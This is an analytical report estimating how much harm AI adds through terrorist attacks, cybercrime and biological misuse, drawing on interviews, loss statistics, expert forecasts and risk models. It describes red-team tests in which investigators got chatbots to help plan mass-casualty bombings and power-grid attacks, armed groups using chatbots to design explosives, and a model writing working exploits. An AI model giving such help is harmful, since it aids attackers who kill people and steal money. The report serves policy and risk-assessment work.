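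The 70 deaths include everyone killed in attacks linked to AI, even those who might have died without it. AI may have added anywhere from none of these deaths, if it made no difference in any case, to all of them, if it was essential in every case. The tracker may also miss many cases. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, point out that many foiled plots never become public and that researchers rarely get full details of successful ones. But a chatbot makes a case more newsworthy, so the public record may exaggerate how common AI use is.

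One of the more serious known cases is the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. The finding does not show that the cell needed ChatGPT.

Attackers also use AI in ways that hardly affect the death toll. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, found three main uses in their database of 2025 plots: learning, visualizing the attack and refining tactics. Learning and better tactics could make an attack deadlier, but a picture of the planned attack probably wouldn't. A teenager arrested in Vienna in April 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives and described violent fantasies to it, but investigators found no imminent plot. A list of AI-linked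 cases could include both him and attackers who killed people.

### What former Boko Haram members described

The most detailed evidence about an armed group comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. Ingram reports in *The handler was the app* that she conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). According to ADF Magazine, a US military publication about African security, some of the people she interviewed had been mid-ranking commanders or technical experts, and their most recent involvement with either group was in 2024.

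They said the groups used AI regularly and had specialized units and internal training for it. Members used it to plan attacks, design explosive devices and fix weapons. Some told Juelich that their group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but neither group has acquired CBRN weapons. Juelich writes that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional."

In one case, ISWAP commanders took an idea from a movie and asked AI how fighters could jump motorcycles over the trenches around military bases. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Ingram writes that the riders then captured the base.

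If this account is accurate, AI helped with a real attack. But the fighters already had the idea, and they still had to practice the jump, which more of them died doing than learned to do. Nobody knows whether, without AI, they would have given up or kept trying and lost more fighters.

The interviews are good evidence that these groups use AI and value it, but weak evidence of how many deaths it adds. Former members may misremember what happened or give the new tool too much credit, and they can't say how the same attacks would have gone without it. The interviews may also understate the present danger, because the interviewees had left by 2024 and AI models have improved greatly since then.

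According to the terrorism index, Islamic State's attacks in Nigeria rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, and the deaths they caused rose from 166 to 384. Deaths per attack therefore fell by about half, from 8.3 to 4.2. This is crude evidence against the idea that AI is mainly making each attack deadlier. AI might still have helped the group attack more often, but so might new recruits, more money or a weaker army.

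### Las Vegas and New Orleans

The Las Vegas bombing on January 1, 2025, shows why an attacker's use of AI doesn't prove that the attack depended on it. The bomber used ChatGPT in his preparations, but he was a soldier in the US Army's Special Forces with years of military training, and he could have looked for the same information elsewhere. ChatGPT may have saved him time, or he might have given up without it. In either case, he was the only person who died, so AI added no deaths among bystanders.

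The New Orleans attack killed 14 people and injured at least 57. Broekaert and Clarke cite the attacker's smart glasses as an example of terrorists adopting consumer technology, but they don't attribute his plan to a chatbot. He could have scouted the street with a phone or on foot, and he needed no technical advice to drive into a crowd. Counting the glasses as AI would add 14 deaths to the AI-linked total, even though AI probably didn't increase the death toll.

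The same attacker had also planted two homemade bombs nearby, but neither exploded. Better technical advice from AI might have made the attack deadlier, but it would not have helped with the ramming, which caused the deaths. AI could therefore probably add much more harm to bombings than to ramming attacks.

AI could add more to other uses of vehicles. Broekaert and Clarke report that terrorists have not yet used self-driving cars to deliver explosives, though analysts have long worried that they could. Some researchers think JNIM may already use AI models to help modify its drones, though the evidence is thin. Drones can also be dangerous without killing many people. In Colombia, 77 attacks with explosive-laden drones in 2024 and 2025 killed 10 people and wounded more than 134.

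### Why a dangerous answer doesn't measure uplift

Undercover investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got four leading chatbots to help them plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the power grid, as Meyer (2026) reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism announced a benchmark in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*. About a third of the responses from 27 leading models gave a would-be attacker usable help.

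These results show that safeguards often fail, but neither measures uplift, because neither compares the chatbots with other available tools. Suppose a chatbot gives one tester a workable plan, and a second tester finds an equally good one in an hour with a search engine. The chatbot has failed a safety test, but its uplift is the roughly one hour of work it saved.

Getting an answer is also only one step in an attack. The attacker must still judge whether it is correct, obtain what it calls for, carry it out and avoid arrest. Experts who judge an answer "usable" may be assuming skills that most attackers lack. A pass-or-fail result is also a poor measure of how much help a model gives. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five of more than 130 models failed a later round of Tech Against Terrorism's testing, but that a single complete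 answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail a model, however many other requests it refused.

A better experiment would randomly give some people a chatbot and others only ordinary resources, then have experts score their plans without knowing who had used what. Researchers can't let participants build bombs, but they could use harmless tasks that require similar planning and troubleshooting. Even this would measure only ability, not how many people want to carry out an attack or how many the police would catch.

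### The case for large uplift

Many attackers are incompetent, so AI could make them much more effective. According to the terrorism index, authorities foiled 97 percent of plots involving a minor between 2022 and 2025, compared with 68 percent of plots involving only adults. The index attributes this partly to young people's poorer planning. If chatbots could make teenage plotters as effective as adults, about 32 percent of their plots would get through instead of 3 percent, roughly a tenfold increase. Minors already account for 42 percent of terrorism investigations in Europe and North America.

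A chatbot can also answer questions about what went wrong, which a manual can't, and someone who is stuck might otherwise give up. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, argues in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) that AI gives people who lack time or ability a "bomb-making coach," though he grants that a determined person will eventually find most information.

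AI may replace accomplices too. Islamic State used to rely on "virtual planners," members in conflict zones who guided attackers over the internet. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that lone attackers now get some of this support from chatbots. This could matter a great deal, because lone attackers in the West are three times as likely to succeed as groups of two or more. Working with accomplices is risky because the police might intercept their messages or one of them might be an informant.

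AI could make up for an organized group's loss of experts. Islamic State's car bombs became less effective toward the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had died. If a chatbot could have taught their replacements, killing the engineers would have protected fewer people.

### The case against

Most of the information these attacks require was available before chatbots. People have found bomb-making instructions in books and magazines and online for decades, and relatively few have used them. This suggests that a lack of information is usually not what stops an attack.

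Practical skill is harder to acquire. Broekaert and Clarke distinguish explicit knowledge, which can be written down, from tacit knowledge, which comes from experience. A chatbot is good at supplying explicit knowledge, such as how to do something or why an attempt may have failed, but a novice still needs practice, and a mistake with explosives can kill the novice. The Mosul example also supports the skeptics, because the group could not simply write down what the engineers had learned from years of trial and error.

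Attackers also need materials and the will to act. Someone may learn from a chatbot what to look for, but they still have to get the materials, and buying them may alert a seller or the police. Many people who fantasize about violence never attempt it, and technical advice doesn't change that.

The comparison between teenagers and adults overstates what AI could do for the same reason. The 97 percent figure measures how often the authorities stop plots, and a teenager who boasts about a plan online may be arrested no matter how good the plan is. Using a chatbot can also create another chance of detection. OpenAI had flagged the conversations of the 18-year-old who carried out a mass school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, but Broekaert and Clarke write that the company failed to act on them appropriately.

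Attackers already have simple methods that work, and someone who can drive into a crowd has little reason to spend months learning to build a bomb. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) writes that guns and bombs made up more than 80 percent of attacks in the last decade, and expects AI to have a subtle effect rather than to transform terrorism overnight. The Council of Europe also notes that many attacks in Europe are low-tech, although technology helps people prepare them.

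Dass expects more attacks to involve AI, but not necessarily more attacks overall or more successful ones. That is the most plausible reading of the Western cases so far. It fits Juelich's interviews less well, because armed groups already have weapons, money and people willing to kill. If such a group lacks only a piece of technical knowledge, AI may supply it.

AI might also add harm by motivating people to attack, which neither side of this argument considers. Emily Klein, who works on online extremism at the organization Moonshot, told DW that chatbots can validate people's grievances and encourage their existing beliefs. She sees no clear evidence that AI is creating more terrorists. If it did, deaths could rise even if chatbots refused every question about weapons, because more people would attempt attacks with the methods they already know.

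### A rough range

No published study appears to estimate how many deaths AI adds to conventional attacks each year, though Brobst's call for companies to give such attacks higher priority depends on that number. The table shows what different assumptions would imply, using the 5,582 terrorism deaths in 2025 as a baseline. That total already includes any deaths AI added. The percentages are hypothetical.

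| Share of terrorism deaths caused by explosives and vehicles | Added deaths if AI raises these deaths by 5% | Added deaths if AI raises them by 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 42 | 209 |
| 40% | 112 | 558 |

The 5 percent column seems more realistic for now. Ramming attacks gain almost nothing from AI, and groups that already know how to build bombs carry out many of the bombings. Broekaert and Clarke, who give no numbers, similarly judge that AI makes the more likely scenarios only moderately worse, though small gains in efficiency can add up. The 25 percent column would be plausible if Juelich's findings proved typical of large armed groups and AI fixed problems that had often caused their attacks to fail.

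Nearly all the added deaths would be outside the West. Even if AI raised terrorism deaths of every kind in Western countries by a quarter from their 2025 level, it would add only about 14 a year. Better evidence from Nigeria, Pakistan or Somalia would therefore narrow the estimate much more than another list of plots in Europe and North America.

The table also leaves out very large attacks, because 2025 had few. The deadliest attack that year killed 120 people, whereas Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, killed 1,150. If AI raised the yearly chance of an attack on that scale by one percentage point, it would add about 12 expected deaths a year. A ten-point increase would add 115, slightly more than the higher estimate in the 5 percent column.

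## How much harm does AI add through cyberattacks and online crime?

AI probably already adds billions of dollars a year to losses from online crime, mostly through fraud. The true figure could be much larger, because online crime costs so much that even a small percentage increase is a lot of money. But the data are too poor to reveal such an increase, and AI also helps people find and fix the flaws that hackers use. Most detailed estimates therefore concern what future AI could add.

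### What online crime costs

Published estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for GovAI, compares 27 estimates and adds its own of about $500 billion a year for hacking and online fraud combined, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

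They rejected the highest estimates, from a 2018 report by the research organization RAND, because these reflect what attackers could destroy in theory. One RAND model counted everything companies own, including cornfields, as exposed to cyberattack. Another produced an estimate of $22.5 trillion, about 22 percent of the world economy.

The $500 billion has three parts.

| Part | Cost per year | Main source |
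|---|---|---|
| Money individuals lose | $200 billion | Survey of about 10,000 American adults in 2020 |
| Losses and recovery costs of businesses and public bodies | $200 billion | UK government survey of 2,180 businesses in 2025 |
| Spending on prevention | $100 billion | Market research on cybersecurity spending |

Such totals involve a lot of guesswork, as the business figure shows. In the UK survey, 43 percent of businesses had a breach or attack in the past year, and 16 percent of those suffered real harm. Their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Averaged over all businesses, that is about $726 each. Lukosiute and colleagues tripled that amount to allow for other incidents, multiplied it by 1.4 million businesses, and scaled it up to include the public sector and then the rest of the world. The result is nearly $180 billion, which they rounded to $200 billion.

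The tripling is a guess. The multiplier could range from 1, if only the worst incident cost anything, to about 20, if each of a typical business's roughly 20 attacks a year cost as much as the worst.

Other research for the same UK department suggests that the business figure may be too low. DSIT's *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* estimates that significant attacks cost UK businesses £14.7 billion a year. Scaling that to the world economy in the same way gives about $600 billion, even without the public sector. The difference may come from very large companies. The survey obtained costs from fewer than 80 businesses with 250 or more employees, so it could easily have missed the few enormous losses that make up much of the total.

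The figure for individuals may also be too low. The American survey asked about six types of crime, which Lukosiute and colleagues assume make up 30 percent of cybercrime against individuals. That was the six types' share of complaints to the FBI in 2019, but by 2024 it had fallen to 14 percent. Using the 2024 share would raise the estimate of individuals' losses from about $200 billion to about $440 billion.

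Nearly all the money individuals lose goes to online fraud. American adults lost an average of $49 each, including $38 to bank and card fraud and less than $1 to extortion, which includes ransomware. Online fraud therefore makes up at least 40 percent of the $500 billion, and most of the rest is the cost of hacking and of defending against it. But fraud and hacking overlap, because many fraudsters use personal data that hackers stole.

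The total leaves out stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations, harm to national security, victims' distress, and harm to the people whom criminals force to run scams. There may be about 120,000 of these forced workers in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia, according to UN estimates cited by Lukosiute and colleagues. AI could reduce the harm to them if automated scams became cheaper than forced labor, or increase it if AI made each captive worker more profitable.

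### Why the FBI's total is so much smaller

Victims reported to the FBI losses of $20.877 billion in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The GovAI estimate is about 24 times as large, for several reasons.

Most people who complain to the FBI live in the United States, and the world economy is 3.8 times the size of the American one. Most victims never report the crime. The head of the FBI's complaint center said complaints represented only 10 to 12 percent of American victims in 2016. The FBI also counts mainly the money criminals took, so it leaves out most of what victims spend on recovery and everything people spend on prevention.

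Lukosiute and colleagues tested the effect of the first two corrections on the $16.6 billion that victims reported for 2024. They multiplied it by 3.8 to include the rest of the world and by 10 to include unreported crime, which gave about $630 billion. This assumes that victims reported 10 percent of crimes. If they had reported 90 percent, the total would have been about $70 billion. The $630 billion estimate is probably too high, because people who lose a lot of money are more likely to report it.

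The Consumer Federation of America made a similar correction for the United States alone. It estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, seven times the reported amount, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This estimate doesn't independently confirm the GovAI figure, because both build on the FBI's data.

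Fraud accounts for $17.7 billion, or 85 percent, of the losses reported to the FBI. That is a much larger share than in the GovAI total, probably because the main costs of hacking are recovery and prevention, which the FBI mostly leaves out. A rise in the FBI's total is therefore good evidence of more fraud but weak evidence of more hacking.

### How much of the loss is due to AI?

In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. That is about 4 percent of all reported losses.

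News coverage such as SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) treats the $893 million as a minimum, and it may well be one for losses in which criminals used AI, since many victims can't tell that a chatbot wrote a message or that software cloned a voice. The harm added by AI could still be lower than $893 million, because some of these victims would have lost the same money to a human caller, and others may have mentioned AI only because the swindler was selling a fake AI investment.

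The Consumer Federation of America puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in the United States at $6.3 billion. That is also about seven times the FBI's number, so the federation seems to have scaled up the reported losses rather than found new evidence about AI. If a third of those losses would not have happened without AI, then AI added about $2 billion in the United States, or about $8 billion worldwide if losses scale with the size of the economy. The one-third share is an assumption, but even a much lower share would mean AI added billions worldwide.

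Total losses can't show how much harm AI adds. By the GovAI estimate, a 2 percent increase in the cost of cybercrime would be $10 billion a year and a 20 percent increase would be $100 billion, both far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Reported losses also rose by 26 percent in a single year, so an extra 2 percent from AI would be undetectable.

Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for more direct signs, such as AI-written code in malware, criminals discussing AI tools in online forums, and changes in staffing at scam operations. A standing panel of experts would use this evidence to judge how much AI had increased each type of crime. The panel would still have to estimate what would have happened without AI, which is difficult even for a single well-studied crime.

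Suppose, for example, that hackers spend months preparing to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. They trick several employees, get into the company's network, hijack an AI tool the exchange uses, and steal $1 billion.

A tally of losses "involving AI" would include the full $1 billion, more than all the AI-related losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025. But if hijacking the tool only raised the hackers' chance of success from 40 to 50 percent, AI would account for a fifth of the loss, or $200 million. Investigators could find out how the hackers got in, but they could only guess how likely the hackers were to succeed without the tool.

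Such a theft would also make it less clear what counts as AI misuse. When a company gives an AI tool access to its systems, hackers gain a new target, whether or not they have good AI of their own. Tests of how well a model can hack would not measure this danger.

### What forecasters expect by 2031

In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how much cybercrime victims would report to the FBI. They gave separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

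| Year | Slow AI progress (median) | Rapid AI progress (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts forecast that losses in 2031 would be $24 billion, or 52 percent, higher with rapid progress. They gave a one-in-four chance that losses in the rapid scenario would reach at least $93 billion. If the $24 billion gap were scaled up in proportion to the world economy, it would be about $90 billion a year worldwide, before any correction for unreported crime.

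These forecasts can't show how much AI adds in total, because both scenarios include AI. In the slow scenario, criminals could use chatbots at least as good as today's, and losses would still more than double from their 2025 level. Losses had also doubled between 2022 and 2025, so the experts may partly have been extending that trend.

Many respondents expected deception to drive the increase, through deepfakes, personalized messages and automated selection of victims. The forecasts are therefore mainly about online fraud, and actual harm might be quite different if AI made hacking much easier but scams no more convincing.

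### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to estimate AI's effect on hacking by modeling nine types of attack in detail. The method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that covers different attackers and targets, such as ransomware from an experienced criminal group.
2. Break each attack into stages, using a standard catalog of hackers' methods called MITRE ATT&CK.
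3. Estimate four factors for attackers who use little or no AI: how many there are, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage a success does.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that might predict changes in those factors. They used Cybench and BountyBench, two collections of hacking tasks.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if AI could reliably do tasks of a given difficulty.
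6. Combine the answers in a computer simulation that draws many random values from each expert's range, to show how uncertain the yearly damage is.

The AI systems available in 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The modeled damage rose much further when AI could do every task in both tests. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI, and no single factor explained most of the increase. The gains were largest in three of the fourteen categories of hacking methods: getting into a system, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

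Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in a Delphi study, but for only one scenario. For the others, Murray and colleagues used language models in the role of experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. For the scenario that both groups assessed, the language models' estimates of the chance of success were close to the humans', but their estimates of AI's effect on quantities such as the number of attackers were lower. If the humans were right, the risk models for the other eight scenarios may understate AI's effect.

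The humans also disagreed with each other much more about these quantities than about the chance of success. This is a serious weakness, because we can learn little from hacking tests about how many more people will try. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The models are more useful for showing where experts disagree. Their results for 2025 are probably out of date, since AI has become much better at hacking.

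### Computer worms

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. In 2017, two worms that damaged data, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused losses of roughly $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates how much AI could add to this risk.

They think the main obstacle to such worms is the need for an "elite exploit." An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An elite exploit gives an attacker extensive remote control of a computer, works on more than 10 million systems, and doesn't require the victim to click on anything.

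The 2017 worms support their view. The US National Security Agency had developed exploits of this kind, which a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Within two months, attackers had used them in both worms. A lack of willing attackers seems to be less of an obstacle, since individual hackers regularly released large worms between 1998 and 2005, until better security put such attacks out of their reach.

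Halstead and Righetti divided potential attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they combined the chance that an attacker could launch a major worm with the chance that it would want to, and assumed damage of $1 billion to $150 billion. They then compared a scenario in which AI stopped improving with one in which AI lets 25 percent of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The second scenario also assumes that the AI has no safeguards and is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it.

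Respondents to the survey estimated that there are roughly 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled hackers. In the scenario, between 2,500 and 25,000 people would therefore gain an ability that now belongs mostly to states. Most of them presumably would not want to cause worldwide damage, but a few who did might be enough to cause it.

In this scenario, AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. Cybersecurity experts and superforecasters also estimated the overall risk in 2026 directly.

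| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, if AI stopped improving | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same chance in the 25 percent scenario | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, if AI stopped improving | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same damage in the 25 percent scenario | $67 billion | $33 billion |

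These direct estimates put the harm AI would add at $23 billion to $52 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti give them less weight because even the figures without further AI progress are about ten times what would be expected from past attacks. Major worms caused an average of around $1 billion in damage a year between 2009 and 2025. The low range is therefore more credible, but it is based on only two attacks and on surveys with 17 to 21 respondents per wave, so one or two different answers could have noticeably changed a median.

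The median superforecaster expected AI to reach this scenario's 25 percent level around 2029 or 2030, and the median expert around 2031 or 2032. The respondents answered between July 2025 and January 2026, when AI was good at finding flaws but poor at writing exploits for them.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos changed that within months. When the company tested its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 working exploits from the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti wrote in July 2026 that the forecasts "now appear conservative" and that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos but without safeguards might meet the 25 percent condition.

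They didn't think anyone had met it yet. No single exploit that Anthropic had described combined all the features of an elite exploit, and the results came from expert teams with large budgets, not moderately skilled individuals. Anthropic had also initially restricted Mythos to about 150 vetted organizations that defend computer systems. The $1 billion to $10 billion is therefore an estimate of the harm AI could add if such a model became freely available, not the harm it adds now.

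### Attacks on the power grid

AI would have to do much more than write exploits to cause a catastrophe on a power grid, though a grid looks like an even more dangerous target. According to GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for about a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

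Van der Merwe found no single technical obstacle like the elite exploit. Attackers would need many different skills and would have to coordinate attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. The most powerful states may already be able to do this, but fear of retaliation strongly discourages them from trying outside a war, so making the attack easier for them might add little risk.

Less skilled attackers would need AI that could supply most of an organization's abilities, not just one missing skill. The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* warns that AI able to carry out an entire attack on critical infrastructure could become a weapon comparable to nuclear arms. Van der Merwe doesn't rule out such AI but expects it would probably pose even more serious risks elsewhere. He therefore considers the $100 billion attack a poor trigger for costly safeguards specific to the grid.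 Attacks that cause $10 billion in damage seem considerably easier, and $10 billion might be a better warning level.

The United States has so far avoided a large-scale breach of its power grid, but a senior energy official said the grid was becoming more vulnerable as it expands (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). There seems to be no estimate of how much harm AI adds to this threat. A dollar figure could miss much of the harm, because a week without power would kill people. At the value per life that Righetti uses, every 1,000 deaths would count as about $8 billion.

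### Defenders have AI too

Software companies can use AI to find the same flaws that hackers look for. In two weeks of work with Mozilla, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser. Fourteen were serious, about a fifth as many as Mozilla had fixed in the previous year. Fixing a flaw before hackers find it reduces expected harm, so AI could add little net harm through hacking, or even reduce it.

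The timing matters because a company can write a fix quickly but can't make everyone install it. Halstead and Righetti think it takes between two weeks and three months for 90 percent of users to install a fix for widely used software. A fix can also help attackers by showing them what was wrong with the old version. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos produced exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the fix becoming available.

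They therefore expect better AI to increase the risk from worms for the first few weeks or months after its release. Defenders could start to benefit after about 6 to 12 months, as companies replace old programs with new ones that AI has already checked. But if a much stronger model comes out every few months, each one could create a new period of danger before the previous period has ended.

One option is to give defenders a head start. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about giving selected companies full access to a powerful model four months before anyone could download it. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, compared with releasing the model to everyone at once. Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough, since defenders may have many flaws to fix.

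The benefits will also be uneven. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that large companies and rich countries account for most cybersecurity spending, while small businesses, hospitals and poorer countries may get little help from AI. A US executive order of June 2026 directs federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, according to S&P Global. If AI protected big banks but not small clinics, the number of successful attacks could fall while the remaining ones did more harm to patients.

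The $500 billion also includes spending on defense. If companies spent an extra $20 billion on security because of AI and stopped every additional attack, the yearly cost of cybercrime would still rise by $20 billion.

Better software does much less to stop online fraud than to stop hacking, because the victim often sends the money willingly. Banks can use AI to spot suspicious payments, but a customer who believes her son is in trouble may insist on the transfer anyway. AI could therefore make hacking less harmful overall and still add billions of dollars a year in fraud losses.

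## How much harm could AI add through biological misuse?

AI could add thousands of expected deaths a year through biological misuse, almost all of them from a small chance that someone starts an epidemic. The most detailed estimate is 12,000 a year, but it is for AI that can teach novices laboratory skills. In the largest trial so far, AI models from mid-2025 did little to help novices finish difficult laboratory work. Models have improved a great deal since then, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of the newer ones.

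### Nine deaths in fifty years

Terrorists have killed very few people with biological agents. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths between 1970 and 2019, five of them from the 2001 US anthrax letters. Terrorists of all kinds killed more than nine people on an average day in 2025. No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic.

This record is a reasonable guide to small attacks. Terrorists using agents that don't spread from person to person would need to carry out more than ten attacks a year, each killing over 100 people, to cause 1,000 deaths a year. Righetti thinks this would be hard, partly because governments would respond after the first few attacks.

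We can infer much less about epidemics from the record. If the chance of a terrorist epidemic had been 0.15 percent a year throughout those fifty years, the chance of seeing none would have been 93 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would have been about 60 percent. The absence of such epidemics is therefore unsurprising at either rate, although the higher rate implies almost seven times as much harm.

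The cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed several times to make biological agents before it turned to nerve gas. Some people think it might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been as accessible then as it is now.

### A model of the lone attacker

Righetti built a model that uses AI test results to estimate risk. It covers attackers who work alone or in groups of up to five, without direction from a state or terrorist organization, and it counts only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. Righetti chose these attackers because lone individuals are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has more room to make a difference. Some critics think such attackers already get too much attention. The model leaves out states and larger groups, so its results probably understate the total danger.

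The model multiplies six numbers. Where the table gives three values, they are for biologists with laboratory PhDs (about 150,000 people), people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM field (20 million), and everyone else with enough money to try (200 million).

| Number in the model | Baseline | After the AI advance |
|---|---|---|
| People with the necessary money | About 220 million | Same |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20%, 1%, 0.1% | 40%, 11%, 1% |
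| Share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding detection | 67%, 26%, 26% | Same |
| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.3, 0.06, 0.02 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | Same |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Same |

Some of these numbers are much better supported than others. Education statistics give a fair count of people with each kind of degree, and natural pandemics show how deadly an epidemic can be. The number of people who would try is much harder to estimate, and Righetti relied partly on comparisons with other rare violence, such as attempts to assassinate American presidents.

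The "AI advance" consists of two hypothetical test results. In the first, a randomized trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, for example from 1 to 11 percent. In the second, AI helps science graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. The model also assumes that companies and governments add no new safeguards in response, so its estimate is conditional on these assumptions and is not a forecast.

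Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The ranges in parentheses are 90 percent intervals.

| Yearly result | Baseline | After the AI advance, with no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15%–12.75%) |
| Chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
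| Expected deaths, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The reviewers estimated that AI would add about 6,000 deaths a year, half as many as Righetti estimated. The six experts among them expected a smaller increase, from 5,000 to 7,000 deaths a year. But the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and numbers before giving their own, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Individual reviewers also disagreed so much that some of their ranges did not overlap.

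In Righetti's model, AI uplift increases the number of people able to carry out an attack elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. This is because most of the newly capable people aren't biologists, and Righetti assumes that biologists are more likely to attempt an attack.

Laboratory help matters most if it also encourages people to make an attempt. If AI raised science graduates' laboratory success rate to 10 percent and changed nothing else, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one in a million capable science graduates also made an attempt each year, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year.

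In a third scenario, AI or some other tool also helps find a more dangerous virus. Expected deaths then rise to about 52,000 a year, mainly because each epidemic would kill more people.

### Why the published numbers don't multiply out

Multiplying the central values gives more expected deaths than the published estimates. Before the AI advance, a 0.15 percent annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, compared with the published 2,000. After the advance, a 1.05 percent chance gives about 26,000, compared with the published 14,000.

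The totals differ because the published ones are medians, while the 2.5 million is a mean. Righetti ran the model 100,000 times, drawing each number at random from its likely range, and reported the middle result. An epidemic in the model usually kills between 100,000 and 10 million people. The median epidemic kills about 1 million, but a few very large ones raise the mean to about 2.5 million. Repeating the multiplication with 1 million deaths per epidemic gives 1,500 and 10,500, which are closer to the published totals.

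Righetti's summary tables also mislabel the third number as the share of people who "would still be caught," when the calculation uses it as the share who succeed.

Using medians matters when comparing threats, because expected harm is an average. If the simulated totals roughly follow a lognormal curve, the lopsided shape that Righetti assumes for many of the inputs, their averages would be about four times their medians. AI would then raise expected deaths from around 8,000 to nearly 60,000 a year. This rough calculation depends heavily on the most extreme outcomes, which are the hardest to estimate. The 12,000 figure is better read as a middling estimate of the added deaths than as their average.

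### A test that AI passed early

A larger survey reached similar results without showing participants a model first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, twice Righetti's baseline, perhaps because the question also covered laboratory accidents.

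The experts then gave new estimates for various levels of AI ability. Their median estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Since each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the increase amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists within months of the survey. Most participants had thought AI would not do so until after 2030.

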